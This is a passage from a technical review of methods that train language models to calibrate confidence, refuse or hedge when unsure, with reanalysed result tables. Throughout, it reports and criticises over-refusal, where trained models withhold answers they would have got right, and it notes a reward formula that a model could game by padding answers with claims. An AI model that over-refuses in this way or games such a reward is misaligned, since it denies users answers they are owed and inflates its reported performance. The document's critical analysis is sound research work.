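In the fourth step, a claim is worth stating if its chance of being true is above 0.6, the same break-even point as in Kang and colleagues' conservative scorer. The table shows the percentage of claims supported by evidence and the AUROC of the confidence scores. FactBench, like LongFact, is a benchmark of long factual answers.

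| Stage | FactBench: supported | FactBench: AUROC | LongFact: supported | LongFact: AUROC | Biographies: supported | Biographies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 77.1 | 0.541 | 74.5 | 0.591 | 45.7 | 0.691 |
| After step 2 | 78.1 | 0.605 | 83.7 | 0.598 | 49.2 | 0.618 |
| After step 3 (calibration) | 82.5 | 0.648 | 89.8 | 0.656 | 64.7 | 0.688 |
| After step 4 (accuracy) | 84.4 | 0.667 | 90.2 | 0.669 | 65.9 | 0.676 |

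The calibration step produced most of the gain in accuracy, including 15.5 points on biographies, even though the two outputs in each pair made the same claims. This result is the best evidence that calibration training can make answers more accurate. A model that has learned to reason about its doubts before choosing its claims may leave out the doubtful ones.

Liu and Wang's larger gain with DPO may come from imitating the 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning rather than from better calibration. When they taught calibration with a Brier reward in reinforcement learning instead of with DPO pairs, the share of supported claims on FactBench rose only from 78.1% to 78.5%. The main biography results also lack claim counts, so they don't show how many true claims the model gave up. On a separate benchmark that measures recall, the trained model scored close to the released one.

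Liu and Wang argue that calibration and accuracy need separate training steps. When they combined the two in one reward, the model reached 83.9% accuracy on FactBench, almost as high as with separate steps. But its AUROC was only 0.62, and about 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were true, so it could easily score well by stating high confidence everywhere.

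However, their combined reward was not a fair test of the RLCR formula. For each claim, it adds the correctness point to one minus the Brier penalty, then subtracts a constant, which was 0.6 in the main experiments. If the model states its confidence accurately, a claim with probability $p$ of being correct therefore adds $p^2 + 0.4$ to the reward on average. Even a claim that is sure to be false adds 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of zero, so the model can increase its reward by listing more claims, whether or not they are true.

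CURE also raised Qwen3 4B's share of supported claims on FactBench from 53.2% to 80.4%. But even after all four steps, only 24.6% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported.

### Answers from retrieved text

*CalibraRL*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies a Brier penalty to a model that answers from documents. Each question comes with five Wikipedia passages from a search system. The model doesn't state a confidence. Instead, the method takes the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence $c$ and gives these rewards:

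$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.5\,(1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 - 0.5\,c^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The reward for a wrong answer is never more than −1, so the model cannot gain by giving nonsense with low confidence. It can also decline to answer, and the reward for declining depends on how often its other attempts at the same question succeed.

The published results give precision (the share of answers that are right), the share of questions with a right answer or a refusal, and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. One can work out from these figures how many questions the model got right and wrong. The table shows averages, in percent, over three question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

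| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Correctness only | 53.8 | 46.1 | 0.1 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL without the Brier penalty | 37.1 | 15.6 | 47.4 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36.0 | 14.2 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness only | 55.3 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL without the Brier penalty | 40.6 | 20.4 | 39.1 | 64.5 |
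| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 40.0 | 19.2 | 40.8 | 65.2 |

CalibraRL's higher precision comes with far fewer right answers, because it declines 40–50% of the questions. Most of this effect comes from the rewards for answering and declining. The Brier penalty adds only 1.4 points of precision for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. With it, both models gave slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones, which suggests the penalty mainly made them decline a little more often.

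CalibraRL reduced calibration error by 31% on average relative to the original models, for example from 0.318 to 0.193 for Llama on Natural Questions. But the error covers only the questions a model answers, and Llama's precision on that dataset rose from 42.9% to 68.7% as it declined more questions. That rise would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model's confidence had not changed. The baseline is also the original model, not CalibraRL without the Brier penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty improved calibration.

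### More accurate answers, or better selection?

A separate test of RLCR compares its effects on accuracy and on selection. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) retrained RLCR as a baseline for their own method, which follows an accuracy target in the prompt. They trained the 4- and 30-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3 on a mixture of mathematics and HotpotQA.

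To measure selection, they applied thresholds $t$ from 0 to 0.9 and withheld every RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. A right answer scored $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and a withheld one 0. The final score is the average over all questions and thresholds. The model trained on correctness alone behaved much the same as the threshold rose. Each arrow goes from that model to RLCR.

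| Test | 4B: accuracy (%) | 4B: selection score | 30B: accuracy (%) | 30B: selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tests, pooled | 58.2 → 57.4 | 0.167 → 0.235 | 64.0 → 64.2 | 0.195 → 0.236 |
| GPQA (science) | 35.9 → 34.0 | −0.090 → 0.069 | 46.5 → 46.8 | 0.026 → 0.123 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 13.8 → 15.6 | −0.173 → −0.004 | 18.2 → 19.1 | −0.198 → −0.173 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 5.2 → 4.8 | −0.213 → −0.094 | 9.4 → 8.9 | −0.309 → −0.311 |

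Overall accuracy again stayed about the same, and selection improved. Results were less encouraging on the two tests of factual recall, where a model that never answered would score 0 and RLCR scored below 0 in all four cases. For the larger model, RLCR made no difference on SimpleQA Verified and little on AA-Omniscience. Training on mathematics and on questions with supporting paragraphs evidently did not teach the model to recognise which obscure facts it didn't know. *Rewarding Doubt* had much better results on trivia after training on trivia, so the training questions probably need to resemble the ones users will ask.

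When a model answers a short question several times, its stated confidence can also help to pick the right answer. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers from an RLCR model and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than a plain majority vote. The gain came from selection, since the individual answers were no better.

Rewarding accurate confidence therefore only partly satisfies the fourth premise. On short questions, the reward for correctness trains the model to answer well, and the calibration term doesn't consistently improve accuracy. The calibration term helps because a reader, a threshold or a weighted vote can then discard weak answers. In long answers, the model can discard some weak claims itself before writing them, which probably explains part of CURE's gain in accuracy.

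## Refusals, hedging and lost detail

Almost every method so far reduces errors partly by making the model say less. Training that stops a model from inventing a nickname for Yo-Yo Ma's cello can also stop it from giving facts it would have got right, so whether the training is worthwhile depends on what the model leaves out.

### Five kinds of caution

Suppose a model always names the cello as Yo-Yo Ma's instrument, gives 1955 as his birth year with a 70% chance of being right, and has never learned his cello's nickname. The table shows five ways the model might be cautious.

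| Behavior | Example | Test | Measures that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | "What is his cello's nickname?" "I don't know." | Made to guess, the model is usually wrong | Accuracy over all questions, which treats it as an error |
| Over-refusal | "What instrument does he play?" "I don't know." | Made to answer, the model is right | Accuracy on answered questions; refusal rates on unanswerable questions |
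| Hedging that matches real uncertainty | "When was he born?" "Probably in 1955." | Answers with this wording are right about as often as it suggests | Factual precision, which gives no credit for the hedge |
| Over-hedging | "What instrument does he play?" "Possibly the cello." | Answers with this wording are nearly always right | Accuracy and factual precision |
| Silent omission | A biography that never mentions the cello | Asked directly, the model names it | Factual precision and refusal rates |

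Detecting over-refusal requires knowing what the model would have answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) collected these answers by first giving GPT-4o multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. It got 63.7% right. In a second phase it could abstain, and its measured confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other factors tested. A model whose refusals follow its confidence this closely will still answer when it is confident in a misconception.

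Refusals are harder to count in long answers. *WildHallucinations* (2024), the source of the WildHalu benchmark, treats an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list drawn from 100 answers by each model. Under this rule, a biography that gives many facts can count as a refusal if it mentions that one date is missing, but not if it leaves the date out without comment.

A more informative figure is the share of withheld answers that would have been right. If training makes a model withhold 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones per 100 questions, that share is a quarter. If a user considers an error as bad as a right answer is good, they benefit as long as the share is below half. Comparing the model's answers before and after training gives only an estimate of the share, because training also changes some of the answers the model still gives.

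### Turning unfamiliar examples into refusals

An early way to teach a model to refuse was to relabel its training data. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. In one version of the method, they replaced the reference answers to the questions it got wrong with expressions of doubt, such as "It is not known."

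The main version of R-Tuning kept the correct answer to every training question and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. This preserves the information in the training data, but the model still trains on unfamiliar facts, which can make it forget other facts.

The table shows results for the replacement version with LLaMA 13B. ParaRel consists of short factual questions. "Same subjects" means the test questions came from the subject areas used in training. All figures are percentages. Those for right and wrong answers after relabelling are calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates.

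| Test | Ordinary training: right | Ordinary training: wrong | Relabelled: right | Relabelled: wrong | Relabelled: refused | Accuracy on answered questions: before training | Accuracy on answered questions: relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 66.5 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 | 78.5 | 87.1 |
| ParaRel, other subjects | 41.8 | 58.2 | 23.0 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 76.1 |
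| MMLU, same subjects | 43.0 | 57.0 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 51.2 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 51.7 | 62.5 | 67.3 |

On the first test, relabelling removed 28 right answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about half of the withheld answers would have been right. On the other three tests, 27% to 36% of the withheld answers would have been right.

The last two columns use only the questions that the relabelled model answered. Before any training, the model got 41.5% of all the questions in the first test right, but 78.5% of the ones it went on to answer after relabelling. Most of the high accuracy after relabelling therefore comes from skipping harder questions, and on MMLU nearly all of it does.

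The effect was worse for a smaller model. After relabelling, LLaMA 7B answered only 9.6% of the MMLU questions from the training subjects and got 46% of those right. That is about 4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 33 after ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the main version on questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer. The 13B model refused 96–98% of them, compared with 2–12% after ordinary training. But none of these questions had an answer, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

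*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes a similar recipe on a larger scale. It follows the principle that this stage of training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge:

1. Take a snippet of text from the pretraining data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times.
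3. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the snippet as the reference, and whether it is informative.
4. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training answer.

Training a model to refuse only when it consistently fails is safer than relying on a single answer, because one unlucky sample no longer teaches it to refuse a question it can usually answer correctly. Meta also added a small set of labeled examples on sensitive topics, where contradictory or false statements are common.

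### Why relabelled models refuse too much

In one earlier experiment, relabelling by correctness cut a model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute such losses to two conflicts in the training data.

The first is between similar questions with opposite labels. A model may correctly say that Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in Chicago, but also place Chicago Rockford International Airport there, although it is in Rockford. Relabelling keeps the answer to the O'Hare question and changes the Rockford answer to "I don't know". The two questions look almost the same inside the model, so it may learn to refuse both. Zhu and colleagues measure how common this is:

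$$\text{conflict rate}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{idk}}|}\sum_{x_i\in D_{\text{idk}}}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{x_j\in D_{\text{ans}}}\cos(r_i,r_j)>\tau\Big]$$

Here $D_{\text{idk}}$ contains the questions labeled "I don't know", $D_{\text{ans}}$ contains those that keep their answers, and $r_i$ is the model's activation vector for question $x_i$. The rate is the share of refusal examples with a very similar answered example. The rate was still substantial even at a similarity threshold $\tau$ of 0.97.

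The second conflict arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay the same. A model asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" may at first say one, then correctly say three partway through training, but its training label is still a refusal.

In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned only on MMLU questions it already answered well. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. The 69% includes rises as small as 0.20 to 0.25, so many of those answers may have stayed wrong.

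Their remedy, CRaFT, chooses the training examples more carefully:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how much its answers agree.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions with the highest scores on both measures, then test it again.
3. Discard questions that the original model usually got wrong but the copy answers better.
4. Keep the known questions with the most consistent answers, and label as "I don't know" the failed questions with the least consistent ones.

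Step 4 separates the two groups, but it also tends to discard confident errors. If a model's answer is always that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute, CRaFT is unlikely to train the model to refuse the question.

The table compares CRaFT with plain relabelling. Each cell gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the remaining responses are refusals. The models were trained on MMLU for the first two tests and on TriviaQA for the other two. ARC-c contains school science questions.

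| Model and test | Before training | Plain relabelling | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-c | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
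| Llama 3 8B, ARC-c | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, so it is odd that it refuses more than plain relabelling in seven of the eight rows, giving fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Of the extra answers it withheld, only 7% would have been right for Llama 2 on Natural Questions, compared with 60% for Llama 3 on ARC-c. The training data for both methods had four refusals for every real answer, which may itself encourage refusing.

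CRaFT still comes out ahead in every row on Zhu and colleagues' own score, which simplifies to

$$\text{score}=R-\frac{R_0}{W_0}\,W$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and $R_0$ and $W_0$ are the shares before. Refusing questions at random would shrink $R$ and $W$ in the same proportion and give a score of zero, so a positive score means that the refusals are selective. The drawback is that the cost of an error depends on how accurate the model was at the start. One error cancels 0.4 right answers for Llama 2 on Natural Questions, but 4.1 for Llama 3 on ARC-c.

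Prompting Llama 3 to say "I don't know" when unsure, without any training, gave 31.1% right and 38.6% wrong answers on Natural Questions. This beats both trained versions by the same score.

### When refusing pays

In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine when a model should refuse. Suppose a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3 and a refusal earns nothing. The expected reward of an answer is then $5p-3$, where $p$ is its probability of being right. Answering is therefore better than refusing only if $p$ is above 0.6, the same break-even point as for the conservative scorer. If a refusal also loses 3 points, answering is better whenever $5p-3>-3$, which holds for any $p$ above zero, even for a wild guess.

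Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with each set of rewards. On MMLU they added a fifth option for abstaining, and on TriviaQA the model could say "I don't know". A random guess among MMLU's four original options has an expected reward of −1.75, which is better than the −3 for abstaining under one set of rewards but worse than the 0 under the other. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more often, and the model that lost nothing abstained more often. On familiar questions, both mostly chose the right answer.

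Vempala and his co-authors, led by Adam Kalai of OpenAI, give a general rule. If a right answer earns 1 point and a refusal 0, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when $p$ is above $t$:

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

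Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, which sets $t$ to zero. Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate a refusal below a passable answer with made-up facts. A model that admits uncertainty therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and his co-authors propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, so that the same model can guess when the penalty is low and refuse when it is high.

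### Training that removes refusals

Rewarding only correct answers also sets the threshold to zero. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect on four models trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems.

As a remedy, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the problems unanswerable, usually by deleting or blurring a condition. In one, the solver must find which number was erased from a list of consecutive integers, but isn't told that the list starts at 1. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to them. In every question, they also instructed the model to reply this way if it did not know the answer.

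Each arrow in the table goes from ordinary reinforcement learning to the version with 10% unanswerable problems. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of unanswerable questions the model refused, and the last two show accuracy on answerable ones.

| Model | Refused: math word problems | Refused: competition problems | Refused: factual questions | Accuracy: GSM8K | Accuracy: AMC |
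|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

Ordinary training almost eliminated refusals, but adding a small share of unanswerable problems restored them in the three larger models. The drop in AMC scores is hard to interpret because the test has only 40 problems and the smallest model lost ten points even though it hardly learned to refuse.

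The test of factual questions includes only unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located, so a refusal rate of 99% does not show whether the model would still answer an ordinary factual question. Some over-refusal is likely, because about 13% of o3-mini's rewritten problems were faulty in a manual check, and training on any that were still answerable rewards the model for refusing questions that have answers.

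### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. The paper compares this with a binary reward that treats refusals as errors. It trains models with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only errors and refusals, the binary reward scores them all the same and the model learns nothing from that group, whereas TruthRL's reward scores the refusals higher. If the group also contains right answers, TruthRL's reward scores those highest, which discourages needless refusals.

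Two models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows the average results, in percent, when the models answered from memory. The relabelled version uses "I don't know" as the answer to training questions that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: refused | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: refused |
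|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, relabelled | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions with TruthRL than with the binary reward. Only 12% of the answers it withheld would have been right, and for Qwen the share was 15%. Qwen still lost a third of its right answers because it had so few to begin with.

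Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing, using Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. The thresholds and shares of right answers below are calculated from their figures.

| Reward for refusing | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

When the threshold was raised from 0.25 to 0.50, only 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. When it was raised again to 0.75, the share was 63%. The model therefore withheld its least accurate answers first, roughly as the theory predicts.

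The paper concludes that a neutral reward for refusing works best. But its score for each version is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, which is what the neutral reward trains the model to maximize. A hospital that considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good would prefer the version in the last row.

Giving the model extra points for refusing questions it had failed in all 256 attempts did not help. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels on these questions go out of date as the model learns, the same problem that Zhu and colleagues found in relabelled data.

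The relabelled Llama refused 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model had solved 83.0%. The model trained on correct answers alone solved only 16.3%, so most of the drop came from the supervised training itself. Many of the refusals may have been correct rather than excessive, because the weakened model would have got those problems wrong.

### Setting the threshold in the prompt

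A fixed penalty for errors trains a model for only one kind of user. To avoid this, an earlier method put a random accuracy target $t$ in each prompt and penalized errors by $t/(1-t)$, but the model's behavior didn't change with the target. He et al., who developed RLEC, found that this probably happened because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains four errors and four refusals. Each error loses 1 point with a target of 0.5 and 9 points with a target of 0.9. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, each error scores −1 and each refusal +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty no longer matters.

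RLEC subtracts the average but skips the division. In the example, the errors then score −0.5 for the lower target and −4.5 for the higher one. Very high targets would dominate training, so RLEC also multiplies all rewards for a given target by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raises $b$ from 0 to 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the threshold at $t$.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused about 19% of questions when its target accuracy was 10% and about 49% when the target was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On the AIME mathematics competition, the model usually met the target, and at low targets it withheld many wrong answers while keeping nearly all the right ones.

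RLEC did much worse on factual recall. Across ten accuracy targets, both the 4- and the 30-billion-parameter models fell short of the target by an average of 37–38 points on SimpleQA Verified and 21–26 points on AA-Omniscience. On both tests, both models also had a negative combined score for correctness and coverage, which is worse than the 0 they would have received for refusing every question. RLCR, trained on the same kinds of questions, had the same weakness.

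### Flagging doubtful claims

A model can also keep its doubtful claims and mark them. Wu and colleagues, who developed UNITcut, tested this with a second method, UNITref. It uses the same confidence scores to find the most uncertain quarter of the claims in the training data, but leaves each answer unchanged and lists its uncertain claims at the end. If an answer has more than ten uncertain claims, UNITref replaces the list with a sentence expressing doubt about most of the answer. If it has none, UNITref adds a statement that the answer is reliable.

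Across all the experiments, the answers themselves were about as accurate and informative with UNITref as after ordinary training. UNITref therefore keeps the detail that UNITcut loses, but it doesn't improve accuracy as UNITcut does. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on all of LFRQA, the precision of biographies was 50.2% after ordinary training, 49.8% with UNITref and 70.5% with UNITcut.

The value of UNITref depends on whether it flags the right claims. Wu and colleagues measure this by averaging the share of false claims the model flags and the share of true claims it leaves unflagged, so flagging at random gives 50%. The Llama model scored 54.2% on biographies, and scores across all models and datasets ranged from about 50% to 55%.

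A score of 54.2% could mean that the model flags 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones. If half of all claims are false, then 58% of flagged claims and 47% of unflagged claims are false. The model would hedge on too many true claims and miss most false ones, and a reader who trusted the unflagged claims would be badly misled.

Some of the weakness comes from the confidence measure. When Wu and colleagues scored the finished answers directly and chose the best possible cut-off, the results still rarely exceeded 65%. The model had learned to predict its own uncertainty fairly well (69% in the Llama example), but that uncertainty was only loosely related to whether its answers were true.

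Simpler signals can work better on short answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of R-Tuning that decides where to add doubt without using reference answers. It samples ten answers to each training question and adds "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers. They measured how well the resulting confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones using average precision, which is 100 for a perfect ranking. On ParaRel questions from the training subjects, LLaMA 13B scored 95.4, compared with 89.4 for sampling agreement after ordinary training. Part of the difference comes from more accurate answers, which also raise average precision.

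A model can also express doubt in the wording of each claim. Wu and colleagues cite *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* by Band and co-authors (2024) as an example of training a model to sound more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong. Kalai and his co-authors point out that even accurate hedges can be useless. A model could truthfully say that it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday, but "I don't know" would be more useful to the reader.

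### Comparing models at equal coverage

Wei and colleagues argue that the purpose of such training is to teach refusal, because a model that gives fewer right answers but reliably refuses when unsure deserves more trust than one that often makes things up. One objection is that refusals also inflate scores that count only the answered questions. A model can be more trustworthy and still have an inflated score, so a fair test compares models that answer the same share of questions.

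In the TruthRL experiments, the relabelled Llama refused 46.6% of questions and the Llama trained with TruthRL refused 48.5%. The TruthRL model answered 31.0% of questions correctly and 20.5% incorrectly, while the relabelled model answered 19.9% correctly and 33.5% incorrectly. The small difference in refusals cannot explain these results, so the TruthRL model either chose better which questions to answer or answered them more accurately, and probably did both.

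For the 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC and RLCR had similar error rates at equal coverage. RLEC was slightly better when all questions were weighted equally, and RLCR was slightly better when all benchmarks were weighted equally. RLEC's main advantage is that it can follow a target directly and reach lower coverage. RLCR needs an outside rule to turn its stated confidence into refusals, and it stated that confidence only in steps of 0.1.

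Methods that learn from documents also need to be checked on both kinds of answers. Zhang and colleagues designed CalibraRL to discourage unnecessary refusals as well as errors, but their results imply that, compared with rewarding correctness alone, about 36% of the answers it withheld would have been right. The share for TruthRL with retrieved documents was about 21%, although the two methods used different questions.

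A single combined score cannot replace such comparisons, because two models that users would find very different can get the same score. If the index of factual recall and hallucination subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, a model could reach the November 2026 best of 54 with 77% right and 23% wrong, or with 54% right and none wrong.

Equal coverage is harder to define for long answers, because every biography leaves something out. The nearest equivalent is to compare errors at an equal number of supported claims. By that standard, UNITcut improved Qwen 3 4B, while Recall Rewrite and the probe-filtered self-training of Mistral reduced errors but also lost many true claims. Readers can look elsewhere when a model says "I don't know", but they can't tell what a shortened biography has left out. An evaluator has to ask for the missing details one by one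 to find out whether the model still has them.
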